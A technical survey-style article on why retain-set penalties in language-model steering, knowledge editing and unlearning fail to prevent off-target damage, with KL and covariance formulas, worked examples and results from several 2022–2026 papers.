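# Off-target damage that retain-set penalties fail to prevent

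## What a retain-set penalty is and what it is meant to protect

A retain-set penalty is a term in a training objective that grows when a language model changes its behaviour on a chosen sample of data, the retain set. Engineers add it when they make a specific change to a trained model and want everything else to stay the same. Off-target damage is harm that the change still does to skills or knowledge it should have left alone.

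A language model reads text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, for each text. An intervention is a deliberate change to a trained model's weights or activations.

### Three kinds of intervention

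A steering vector changes a model's activations. In the simplest version, a developer adds one fixed vector at some layer while the model runs. For instance, adding a vector that pushes the model towards refusing makes it turn down more requests for help with a crime. The vector can be trained. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes freezing the model and adjusting only the vector to make one set of completions more likely and another less likely.

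A knowledge edit changes a model's weights to replace one stored fact with another. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of changing Michael Jordan's sport to baseball. The edited model should give the new answer however the question is worded, and its answers about Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson should stay the same.

Unlearning is training that removes chosen knowledge or behaviour from a model. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark based on 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A model is first trained on all of them, then must forget 2, 10 or 20 authors and remember the rest. Because the authors are fictional, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else.

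The refusals, Jordan's sport and the unwanted authors are the targets of these interventions. Training on the target alone can destroy knowledge the model should keep. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) made a Llama 2 model forget a set of BBC news articles by gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run backwards. Without a retain-set penalty, the model scored 0 on knowledge of the articles it was meant to remember. One common penalty raised that score to 23.1 and another raised it to 34.2. Both also weakened the forgetting, with scores on the unwanted articles of 27.1 and 28.9 respectively, compared with 0 without a penalty.

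### The common objective

Most versions of the penalty are variants of one formula:

L(θ) = L_target(θ) + λ · (1/N) · Σ KL( p₀(· | c) ‖ p_θ(· | c) )

Here θ is whatever the intervention trains, either the model's weights or the entries of a steering vector. L_target is a loss that falls as the intervention succeeds. For the Jordan edit, it falls as "baseball" becomes more likely, and for gradient ascent, it is the usual training loss on the unwanted data with its sign reversed. The sum runs over N contexts c, each the beginning of a text in the retain set. p₀(· | c) is the original model's probability distribution over the next token, and p_θ(· | c) is the changed model's. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

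KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

with the sum over all tokens x. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose only two tokens could come next. The original model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the changed model gives 0.8 and 0.2. Then the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2), which is 0.106 − 0.069, or about 0.037 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The penalty is λ times the average of such numbers over the retain set.

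Maini and colleagues use this formula with λ equal to 1, averaging first over the tokens of each text and then over the texts. To save computation, they limit the number of retain examples in each pass to the number of examples to forget. When a model is trained to forget two authors, each pass therefore includes at most 40 of the 3,960 remaining question-answer pairs.

The divergence depends on which distribution comes first. In the example above, swapping them changes it from 0.037 to 0.044. The gap widens when the changed model gives a higher probability to a token that was very unlikely under the original. If that token's probability goes from 0.001 to 0.05, the divergence is 0.046 with the original model first and 0.148 with the changed model first. Maini and colleagues put the original first, while Wang and colleagues put the changed model first. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language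 Models* (2026) also puts the changed model first, but it departs from the formula by measuring the divergence on text that the steered model generates, adding up the expected divergence at each position. This covers what the model produces, but it makes training harder because every adjustment to the steering also changes the text on which the penalty depends. The method ends up using a simpler substitute for the KL term.

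A retain-set penalty discourages change without forbidding it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the compromise in one dimension. The retain loss is a parabola with curvature F_r and its minimum at 0, and the forget loss is a parabola with curvature F_f and its minimum at d. They minimise the retain loss minus λ times the forget loss, and the solution is −λ·F_f·d / (F_r − λ·F_f). With F_r = 4 and λ, F_f and d all equal to 1, the solution is −1/3, so the model ends up away from the retain set's optimum at 0. If λ·F_f exceeds F_r, there is no minimum, and the forget term pushes the model ever further from 0.

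### Other forms of the penalty

The simplest alternative to a KL penalty is to keep training the model on the retain set with the ordinary loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. This doesn't require a copy of the original model. It protects something slightly different, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, whereas KL compares the whole distribution. The ordinary loss can also fall below its starting value if the model learns the retain texts better than it knew them before.

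Some penalties are narrower than KL. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) re-optimises a steering vector with two penalty terms. One grows if the model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the other grows if it becomes more likely to refuse harmless ones. Both terms apply only to the tokens that signal a refusal. A full KL term would also penalise the change in style or content that the vector is meant to produce.

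Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, compares activations instead of outputs. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, by Dang, Pham and colleagues, describes a loss with two parts. The first pushes the activations at one layer towards a fixed random vector when the model processes text from the forget set. The second, the retain penalty, is α times the squared distance, on retain text, between the activations of the changed model and those of a frozen copy of the original. In the experiments of *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), α is 1,200. This value can't be compared directly with λ, because squared distances between activations and divergences between probabilities are on different scales.

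Knowledge editors mostly use a covariance penalty, which rests on a particular picture of how a model stores facts. Take one weight matrix W in the middle of the network. Its input on reading "Michael Jordan" serves as a key, and its output, which carries what the model knows about Jordan, serves as a value. On this view the layer is a lookup table. Stack the keys of everything worth preserving as the columns of a matrix K₀ and the matching values as V₀, so that W·K₀ = V₀. Let K₁ hold the keys of the facts to edit and V₁ the values that would produce the new answers. The editor looks for a change Δ to the weights that minimises

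‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

Since W·K₀ already equals V₀, the second term is just λ‖ΔK₀‖², the squared change in the layer's outputs on the preserved keys.

That term depends on the keys only through C, the average of the outer products kkᵀ over the retain set (an uncentred covariance), so it doesn't require a list of them. Nobody can list everything a model has learned, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They typically set λ to about 15,000. The best change then has an exact formula, Δ = R·K₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − W·K₁ is the gap between the values the edit calls for and the values the layer gives now. The update is smaller in directions where C is large.

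Suppose, for example, that a layer has only two inputs, which are uncorrelated on the retain set. The first has an average square of 1 there, and the second has an average square of 0.001. A change in the layer's response to the first input then raises the penalty a thousand times as much as an equal change in its response to the second. As far as possible, an edit will therefore change the response to the second input instead of the first.

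Null-space projection forbids changes to the layer's outputs on preserved keys instead of penalizing them. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) takes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are the independent directions in which the preserved keys vary, and discards every direction that the keys use appreciably. It builds a projection matrix P from the rest and applies ΔP in place of Δ. If PK₀ = 0, then (W + ΔP)K₀ = W·K₀ = V₀, so the layer's output on every preserved key does not change. *AlphaEdit* therefore drops the penalty on K₀, but keeps a small term that limits the size of the update and, when edits are made in sequence, a term that protects the earlier ones. P depends only on K₀, so it can be computed once and reused for any number of edits. In practice eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, and *AlphaEdit* treats anything up to 0.01 as zero. In the two-input example, that cut-off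 would block any change along the first input and leave changes along the second unrestricted. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) uses the projection but also restores the penalty, to limit the changes to preserved outputs that this approximation allows.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) applies the same technique to steering. It computes the steering vector as Δh, where h is the current activation and Δ is a matrix that makes Δh nearly zero for harmless prompts. The vector pushes activations towards refusal on harmful prompts and leaves them almost unchanged on harmless ones.

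All these guarantees concern the sample. Even an exact null space protects one layer's output on the keys in K₀, but the edit may considerably change that layer's output on a key unlike any of them.

### What serves as the retain set

Wikipedia text is the usual retain data for editing and for removing hazardous knowledge. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) uses it when removing dangerous biology knowledge because its content is "presumed unrelated" to the forget set. The paper also adds worked mathematical solutions to protect the model's reasoning, which encyclopedia text may not exercise. Generic chat data are common for steering. *PatchBench* (2026), which measures side effects of steering, takes its harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and from COCONOT. Other work uses benchmark questions. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) mentions MMLU, a collection of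 multiple-choice exam questions, alongside purpose-built sets of general knowledge.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such broad samples the world set. It contrasts them with a neighbour set, which is data close to the target that the model should still keep. Data can be close to the target in subject or only in form. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, for example, a model has to forget Benedetto Varchi, a Renaissance historian. Its neighbours include people directly connected with Varchi, other Italian historians of roughly that period, and even the question "When was Donald Trump born?", which has the same form as a question about Varchi's birth. Neighbours are harder to protect because they share so much with the target. In the data that *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* uses, biology retain texts share 20.8% of their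 single words with the forget set, and cybersecurity retain texts share 27.5%.

The retain set also has to leave out the behaviour that the intervention is meant to change. *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) uses a KL penalty to train a model so that steering vectors disturb it less on ordinary questions, and only then steers it. In principle, this training could have cancelled the steering altogether. It did not, because the training questions came from a general question-answering set and looked nothing like the jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) on which the vector had to work. The penalty therefore also fails to protect any other behaviour that the retain set leaves out.

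### What counts as damage

A change counts as damage only by comparison with a reference, which for steering and editing is normally the original model. In an experiment in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), two of the methods used to edit the model to give Pierre Curie's field as medicine also left it describing another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist. The unedited model had wrongly called Millikan an astronomer. A penalty tied to the original model protects its existing behavior, including its errors, so it would have preserved "astronomer".

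Unlearning can also be judged against a model trained from scratch without the removed data, rather than against the original model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word "unlearning" should apply only where the aim is to match such a retrained model. The choice of reference can determine whether a lost skill counts as damage. In one of their cases, a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to remove it. If that data made the model better at mathematics in general, a model retrained without it would be worse at mathematics, so a faithful unlearning method should cause the same drop, even though it would count as damage relative to the original model. Conversely, if a removed fact appears elsewhere in the training data, the retrained model can still produce it, and the unlearned model should too.

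Retraining a large model for reference is usually too expensive. Yoon and colleagues accept a substitute, such as the last version saved before the data was added, as long as researchers state what it represents. Maini and colleagues don't need a substitute because training a second model on data about only the remaining authors takes little compute. For hazardous knowledge, there is often no definite set of documents to leave out, so the practical standard is the original model without the hazardous knowledge. The KL penalty in the common objective always compares the unlearned model with the original, so it can penalize the loss of skills that a retrained model would also lack.

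A model can stay close to its reference on the retain set and still suffer damage of these kinds:

- loss of skills that the retain set does not exercise
- rare failures that barely move an average
- neighbour damage, the loss of knowledge similar to the target
- contradictions, when facts that depend on an edited fact do not change with it
- build-up, as small errors from many successive edits add together
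- broken text, such as endless repetition of a word

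## Capabilities that the retain data leave out

If an intervention makes a model worse at arithmetic but barely changes its predictions on the retain texts, the retain-set penalty stays low and does nothing to prevent the damage.

For a KL penalty and a small change, this follows from a simple approximation. Let δ be the change in whatever the intervention trains. Let J_c·δ be the resulting change in the logits after context c, which are the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. Then

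KL( p₀(· | c) ‖ p_θ(· | c) ) ≈ ½ · Var( J_c·δ )

where the variance runs over next tokens drawn from p₀. A change that leaves the logits alone in every retain context adds nothing to the penalty, however much it alters them elsewhere. A change that shows up only faintly costs almost nothing, because the cost goes with the square: a tenth of the effect on the logits gives a hundredth of the penalty.

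Skills outside the retain set still get some protection, because a model uses many of the same internal directions for different kinds of text. An unlearning experiment in *RA²* (2026) cut the retain set from 500 Wikipedia passages (from WikiText) to 25, and repeated the 25 to keep the amount of training the same. The score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, was 56.6 with 500 passages and 56.0 with 25. At the sizes in between it varied from 52.9 to 55.9, with no steady decline. The size of a retain set is a poor guide to what it protects, because more text of the same kind adds few new directions.

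### How a penalty moves damage

In knowledge editing the effect can be worked out exactly. Take one weight matrix with a covariance penalty, where K holds the keys of the facts to edit and R is the change in output that they require. Suppose that the edits must succeed exactly, so that ΔW·K = R. Among all the updates that satisfy this, the editor wants the one with the smallest penalty, tr(ΔW·C·ΔWᵀ), which is the average squared change in the layer's output on the retain set. Setting the derivative to zero with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives 2ΔW·C = Λ·Kᵀ, and therefore ΔW = ½Λ·Kᵀ·C⁻¹. The condition ΔW·K = R then fixes Λ, and the result is

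ΔW = R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) derive this formula for any number of simultaneous edits in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*. With a single edit, it reduces to ROME, the method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, has the same two goals but tolerates a small error in the edits. This difference matters little for single edits. When Gupta and colleagues made 1,000 edits, one at a time, in one layer of the model GPT-J, both methods scored 92.34 out of 100 on a measure that combines whether the edit succeeds, whether it holds when the prompt is reworded, and whether neighbouring facts are preserved.

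Now suppose that the layer has only two inputs. The first is active when the model reads prose and the second when it does mathematics. The retain set is encyclopedia text, so C = diag(100, 1). The fact to edit has the key k = (1, 1), which uses both inputs equally, and R is a single number. Then C⁻¹k = (0.01, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.01, so

ΔW = R · (0.01, 1) / 1.01 ≈ R · (0.01, 0.99)

The layer's response changes by about 0.01 of the edit for a pure prose key, (1, 0), and by 0.99 of the edit for a pure maths key, (0, 1). With no retain data (C = I), each response would change by 0.5 of the edit.

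The two shares add up to 1 whatever C is, because the edit has to produce the full R on the key (1, 1). In this layer, the penalty can therefore only move damage from prose to maths, not remove it. Measured on the retain set, the protected edit does 0.99R² of damage, 96% less than the even split's 25.25R². But suppose that the model's users need maths as much as prose, so that the right covariance would have been diag(100, 100). By that measure, the protected edit does 98R² of damage, nearly twice the even split's 50R².

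Real layers have far more inputs, and the keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 dimensions. Gupta and colleagues point out that C has an inverse only if the retain set supplies at least that many independent keys, a condition that editors easily meet. But C is invertible as long as every direction has some weight, however small. In the example, C is invertible and the maths input still receives 99% of the edit.

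### Wikipedia as a sample of everything a model can do

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, tested how using Wikipedia text for C, the usual choice, affects skills that encyclopedia articles rarely involve.

They first proved that the choice can't be corrected on the output side of the layer. A more refined penalty, tr(G·ΔW·C·ΔWᵀ), would weight each change in the output by its effect on the model's predictions, where G is the average outer product of the gradients at the layer's output. But G cancels, so it can't protect the outputs that matter for mathematics, and the best update is the formula above for any G. Any other update that makes the same edits is the best one plus some D with D·K = 0. When the penalty is expanded, the cross term contains D·K and vanishes, and the only other term in D can't be negative. Adding D therefore never lowers the penalty, whatever G is. The formulas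 for MEMIT and AlphaEdit contain no G. Whether an editor needs C at all is disputed, but in editors of this kind the retain data can affect the update only through C.

The main experiment used OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a model whose pretraining data are public. Kwon and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 2,000 false facts in one batch and varied only the text used to estimate C. One version used the standard Wikipedia sample, and another used the Wikipedia portion of a different corpus, Dolma. A third reproduced the model's pretraining mix, which is 95.4% web pages, 2.1% code, 2.1% scientific papers, 0.6% mathematics and 0.1% Wikipedia. The fourth used text generated by the model itself. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GSM8K consists of school-level maths word problems, HumanEval of programming tasks and ARC-Challenge of science questions. HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense.

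| Benchmark | Before editing | Wikipedia | Dolma's Wikipedia | Pretraining mix | Self-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.3 | 35.2 | 37.8 | 48.5 | 48.3 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 14.0 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 59.2 | 52.7 | 55.0 | 55.2 | 54.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 58.8 | 50.5 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 50.3 |
| HellaSwag | 83.3 | 77.6 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| WinoGrande | 71.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 68.9 |

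With the standard Wikipedia sample, the model lost 11% of its original score on MMLU, 54% on GSM8K and 64% on HumanEval. The pretraining mix recovered 13.3 points on GSM8K and 9.8 on HumanEval, but made little difference on HellaSwag or WinoGrande, where scores had already held up fairly well with Wikipedia.

The maths result fits the two-input example, but the programming result is weaker evidence than it looks. With one attempt at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, the model's scores correspond to 23 solved with the standard Wikipedia sample, 38 with Dolma's Wikipedia text and 39 with the pretraining mix. Nearly all the gain therefore came from replacing one sample of encyclopedic prose with another, and the code in the pretraining mix accounts for at most one further problem.

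Part of the gain may also come from weaker editing, since an editor that changes less usually does less damage. With the standard sample, the edited model correctly predicted 82.9% of the tokens in the new answers, compared with 78.7% with the pretraining mix and 76.7% with self-generated text.

Kwon and colleagues propose using text generated by the model itself, since developers rarely publish their training data. The model writes 100,000 texts of up to 256 tokens, and the editor computes C from them. Each text begins with a vocabulary token picked at random. Without this token, more than half of OLMo-2's texts open with the marker for an assistant's turn in a chat, and most continue as worked problems, refusals or explanations. With it, the texts range over database queries, web pages, C++, French and mathematical proofs. Generating them takes about two hours per model.

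On OLMo-2, text generated by the model itself did about as well as the true pretraining mix. Kwon and colleagues suggest that later training, such as instruction tuning, moves a model away from its pretraining data, so its own text better represents its current state. As support, they compare how predictable the model finds documents from each source, and its own texts come closest to its post-training data. But predictability is one number per document, so two sets of text can be equally predictable while giving a layer different inputs, and their own proof shows that only the inputs matter to the editor.

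The effect was largest in Qwen3-8B, which scored 88.2% on GSM8K before editing. After a batch of 20,000 edits with *AlphaEdit*, it scored 10.9% when C came from Wikipedia and 79.9% when C came from text the model had generated. However, many of the edits in large batches failed. With Wikipedia, the model predicted 80.9% of the new answers' tokens correctly after a batch of 5,000 edits but only 38.8% after 20,000. With its own text, it predicted 72.8% correctly after 5,000 and 47.4% after 10,000. Its GSM8K score with its own text rose slightly with batch size, from 74.6% at 5,000 edits to 75.9% at 10,000 and 79.9% at 20,000. Larger batches evidently disturbed the model less, probably because each edit had less effect.

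A batch of 5,000 MEMIT edits to the same model gives a fairer comparison, because the edits succeeded at similar rates, on 76.7% of tokens with Wikipedia and 71.8% with self-generated text. The edited model scored 31.9% on GSM8K with Wikipedia and 68.9% with self-generated text. On HumanEval, it scored 12.8% and 45.1%, respectively. The five-point difference in editing success is unlikely to explain gaps of more than thirty points.

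Not every model showed the benefit. On OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K accuracy stayed above 71% after 20,000 *AlphaEdit* edits with either source. Either Wikipedia covered enough of what those two models use for mathematics, or the edits were too weak to do much harm. With Wikipedia, the two models predicted only 24.9% and 38.6% of the tokens in the new answers.

Broader data also moved some of the damage back towards factual recall. Kwon and colleagues measured how often an edited model still answers correctly about subjects related to the edited ones. After 5,000 sequential *AlphaEdit* edits to Qwen3-8B, that figure was 57.3% with Wikipedia and 36.9% with self-generated text, while GSM8K accuracy was 0.2% with Wikipedia and 56.5% with self-generated text. On OLMo-2, after the 2,000 MEMIT edits, the figure for related subjects was 48.1% with Wikipedia, 45.4% with the pretraining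 mix and 42.9% with self-generated text. This measure shows a trade-off, although Kwon and colleagues describe their method as an improvement on average without a trade-off in editing quality. The likely reason is that encyclopedia text puts most of its weight on the directions the model uses to recall facts, and a mixture that includes code and conversation puts less weight there.

### Steering within a budget

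A developer can limit a steering vector more directly than with a penalty by running capability tests at several strengths and keeping only the strengths that pass. These tests are protected benchmarks, and like a retain set, they leave out some capabilities.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studied steering vectors in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). The vectors came from contrastive activation addition, which takes pairs of answers to the same question, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite, and averages the difference in the model's activations. The seven behaviours included refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 cases.

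For each behaviour in each model, Raj first chose the layer where steering had the most effect, without looking at capabilities. Raj then considered nine steering strengths, which were zero and four settings in each direction. The protected benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. For each benchmark, Raj computed a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A strength was allowed if the lower end of every interval showed a drop no larger than the budget, which was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj picked the allowed strength that changed the behaviour most, froze the setting, and tested it on new questions for the behaviour and the three benchmarks.

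At the 1-point budget, the rule chose no steering in 32 of the 56 cases. Of the remaining 24 settings, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 (37.5%) also stayed within the budget. At 3 points, 40 of 55 settings passed both tests (72.7%), and at 5 points, 43 of 56 did (76.8%). The behavioural effects carried over to new data, with the probability of the matching answer rising by a mean of 0.125 on the data used for selection and 0.124 on new data. The capability results did not carry over, although Raj notes that some failures at the 1-point budget may reflect only the width of the confidence intervals.

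These tests used new questions from the same three benchmarks. Raj also tested on GSM8K and WikiText-2, which had played no part in choosing the settings. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the loss allowed on any protected benchmark. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 6.63%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss rose by about 0.064 nats per token.

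All 56 GSM8K cases used the same 64 questions. With so few questions, only 14 cases had a confidence interval that excluded zero. The average is better supported than most single cases, but the shared questions mean that the cases aren't 56 independent tests. The result shows that steering which passes the protected benchmarks can damage mathematics, but not that it usually does so for any particular behaviour or model.

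The protected benchmarks also differ from GSM8K in form. In all three, the model only has to prefer one of several given answers. On GSM8K it has to write out a solution, and the vector acts on every token it writes. Some of the loss may therefore occur because the protected set lacks long answers, rather than because it lacks mathematics. If so, adding a multiple-choice maths test to the protected set would not have caught that part of the loss.

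The budget did limit the unprotected damage indirectly, by ruling out the strongest settings. Across the 56 cases, the rank correlation between steering strength and loss was 0.57 for GSM8K and 0.82 for WikiText-2. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports a similar pattern over a wider set of side effects, with the intended effect and the side effects generally both growing as strength increases. On both models tested, no activation steering method achieved a stronger intended effect than a plain written instruction without also causing more side effects overall. A tight budget on three benchmarks thus roughly limits damage everywhere, but it limits the loss in mathematics only to the extent that this loss correlates with damage to the protected scores.

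Two interventions can have the same KL penalty on a sample and very different effects outside it. As a control, Raj scaled random vectors until they caused about the same average KL divergence as the real steering vector on 48 prompts about other behaviours. In each of the four models, the random vectors changed the target behaviour by at most 0.014 on average, while the real vectors changed it by 0.081 to 0.168.

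### Unlearning everything outside the retain set

In the experiments so far, nobody wanted the loss of unlisted skills. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, cause it deliberately. They want a model for a single field, such as medicine, that has no harmful abilities left for an attacker to bring out. Listing every harmful request is impossible, so they list only what the model should keep and train it to forget the rest. They minimise

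L(θ) = λ · E[ log p_θ(x) ], x written by the model + (1 − λ) · E[ −log p_θ(x) ], x from the retain set

The first term makes the model's predictions on its own text more uniform, until every next token is about equally likely. The second is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, here 52,000 medical instructions and answers. At run time, the system gives a fixed refusal whenever the predictions are close enough to uniform.

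In experiments by Sasaki and colleagues, the same procedure wiped out or improved maths ability depending on whether the retain data included maths. With medical retain data, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on four medical multiple-choice tests fell from 50.6% to 47.5%, and a judge model's rating of its written answers to medical instructions fell from 4.17 to 4.12 out of 5. The success rate of one set of jailbreak prompts fell from 29.2% to 0.3%. Outside medicine, the model's GSM8K score fell from 71.3% to 0.4%, and its MMLU score fell from 44.2% to 23.1%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. When the retain data were maths problems instead, all four models tested ended with better maths scores than they started with.

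Some abilities outside medicine partly survived. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, fell from 76.3% to 47.9%, which is still well above chance. Sasaki and colleagues found that many of the general inputs the smallest Llama model had kept were close to medicine, such as instructions about health and care or questions about biology. As in the experiment with 25 WikiText passages, protection extended to inputs that the model represents similarly to the retain data.

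Ordinary interventions do less damage than *Exclusive Unlearning*, because they don't train the model to fail on everything outside the retain data. The forget term in *Exclusive Unlearning* acts on mathematics directly, whereas a knowledge edit affects it only by accident. A score near zero also doesn't prove that a skill is gone from the weights. After Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned one of their models on 400 everyday instructions, the success rate of attacks rose to about 40%, so unlearning had suppressed the harmful abilities without erasing them.

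*Exclusive Unlearning* uses text generated by the model itself to choose what to destroy, while *Moir* uses such text to choose what to preserve. Both assume that this text is a good sample of the model's abilities. Sasaki and colleagues tested the assumption by replacing the self-generated text with Wikipedia or with the Pile, a large mixed corpus. Self-generated text produced the strongest forgetting, which gives *Moir*'s assumption some support, though the experiment was quite different.

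### Whether a broader retain set is a cure

Broader retain data can prevent damage if the edit can fall on an input that no useful skill needs. Suppose the example has such a third input and the retain set now includes maths, so that C = diag(100, 100, 1), and the new key is (1, 1, 1). The formula then puts 98% of the edit on the third input and about 1% each on prose and maths, so both skills are nearly safe. With only the prose and maths inputs, adding maths to the retain set gives C = diag(100, 100) and returns the edit to an even split between them.

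No retain set can list everything a model should keep. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) stress that the facts to forget are a finite list, while the facts to keep include everything else the model knows. They built a retain set with topics at many distances from the target, questions that share its wording or sentence form, and general knowledge. They compared it with a simpler set when removing knowledge of the Challenger disaster from a small Llama model. The original model answered 51.1% of the held-out retain questions correctly. After gradient ascent with an ordinary loss on the retain set, the model answered 23.8% correctly when trained on the simpler data and 45.2% when trained on the richer data. Five of the six methods tested scored higher with the richer data, and the sixth scored one point lower. The richer data also included more kinds of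 questions about the target, so the retain set may not account for all of the improvement.

Some of this protection extended to topics absent from the training data. When Peleg and colleagues removed four topics in turn with their own method, accuracy on the most distant topics, none of which appeared in training, fell from 57.2% to 54.6%. The largest remaining loss was on facts closest to the target. A retain set therefore doesn't need an example of every skill, as long as it has examples that use the same directions as the missing skills.

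Broadening the retain set can also weaken forgetting. *CLUE* (2025) removed hazardous cybersecurity knowledge while using between one and ten specific tasks as the retain set. With seven tasks, general ability matched the level reached when MMLU served as the retain set, but forgetting became weaker as the number of tasks grew. MEMIT's formula predicts such a trade-off. Its penalty allows an edit to be incomplete, and for a single key the fraction that takes effect is s / (1 + s), with s = kᵀC⁻¹k / λ. In the two-input example with λ = 0.01, 99% of the edit takes effect when C = diag(100, 1). When C = diag(100, 100), only 67% does, because the broader retain set heavily penalizes changes in every direction.

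In the extreme case, when the target and retained skills use the same directions, the penalty can cancel the intervention. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) describes an attempt to remove three branches of mathematics, including geometry and number theory, from a small Qwen model while keeping the others. Gradient ascent alone cut the number of correct answers in the target branches from 45 to 22 out of 150, but accuracy fell by 10.5 points in the other branches and by 6.25 points on GSM8K. Adding a retain loss on the other branches, at a strength that preserved the model's general ability, nearly eliminated those drops, but it also nearly eliminated the forgetting, and the model still answered 44 of the 150 target questions correctly.

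The benefit of better retain data can also run out as edits accumulate. With self-generated text, OLMo-2 scored 69.7% on GSM8K after a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits, 48.3% after 2,000, 21.1% after 3,000 and 3.0% after 5,000. With Wikipedia, it scored 64.2%, 35.1%, 13.3% and 0.9%. Even with the pretraining mix, it scored only 5.1% after 5,000 edits. Linear interpolation between the Wikipedia scores puts 21.1% at about 2,600 edits, so self-generated text delayed the drop to that score by only about 400 edits. The delay was much longer for Qwen3-8B, which scored 68.9% after 5,000 edits with self-generated text and fell to the same score after about 2,700 with Wikipedia.

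## Rare failures behind a low average, and the cost of a stronger penalty

Even when a retain set covers every skill that matters, the penalty can fail to prevent damage. The penalty is an average over prompts, so it can stay low when the model gets much worse on a few prompts but hardly changes on the rest. Increasing the penalty weight λ reduces the damage, but it also weakens the intended change.

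### What a low average allows

Suppose an intervention changes the model's predictions by 0.005 nats on 99% of prompts and by 2 nats on the other 1%. The average is 0.99 · 0.005 + 0.01 · 2, or about 0.025 nats. If only two tokens could come next, a change of 0.005 nats could lower one token's probability from 0.90 to about 0.87, which few users would notice. A fall from 0.95 to 0.10 is a change of about 2 nats, so on the rare prompts the model usually gives a different answer. Another intervention might lower a probability from 0.90 to 0.82 on every prompt and never change the most likely token. Its average is also about 0.025 nats, so both interventions receive the same penalty.

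A low average limits how common severe failures can be. At 0.025 nats, at most 1.25% of prompts can have a divergence of 2 nats or more, but that still allows 12,500 failures a day in a service that answers a million prompts a day. Training also pushes hardest against the worst failures, which supply 80% of the penalty in the example, but only when the current batch includes one. A batch of 16 random prompts has about a 15% chance of including one. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, point out that most unlearning methods judge each step's effect on retained behaviour from such small samples. Their method uses a matrix computed from the whole retain set, though that matrix is also an average.

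A low average can also hide a failure within a single answer. A divergence of 2 nats on one token of a 200-token answer adds only 0.01 nats to that answer's average, even if the token is the dose in a medical instruction. The changed model may also give a bizarre reply to any prompt one time in a hundred. If the original model would almost never have given that reply, the divergence is only about 0.01 nats when the original model is the first argument. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) describes a related problem in unlearning, in which a model can have a small divergence from the retain distribution and still give noticeable probability to the material it was supposed to forget.

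An average can also hide damage to a whole group of examples. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) made an image classifier forget aquarium fish while trying to keep the 99 other classes in CIFAR-100, a standard image collection. With DELETE, an existing method, accuracy on training pictures stayed at 98.37% for the 95 classes unrelated to fish but fell from 100% to 3.57% for the four other classes of fish. The average over all 99 classes is 94.5%, which looks like a mild loss.

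Cheng and colleagues also found that a constant mean can hide large rises and falls in individual losses. They held the mean loss on the forgotten pictures steady while restoring accuracy on the other fish, but the classifier began to recognise some of the forgotten pictures again. Losses fell on the pictures that most resembled the other fish and rose on the rest. They therefore penalise changes in the whole distribution of losses, using the Wasserstein-2 distance. To calculate it, they sort the losses before and after, compare them rank by rank, and take the square root of the mean squared difference. If two losses of 3 become 0.1 and 5.9, the mean is still 3 but the distance is 2.9. Accuracy on the forgotten training pictures was 18.87% without this penalty and 0% with it.

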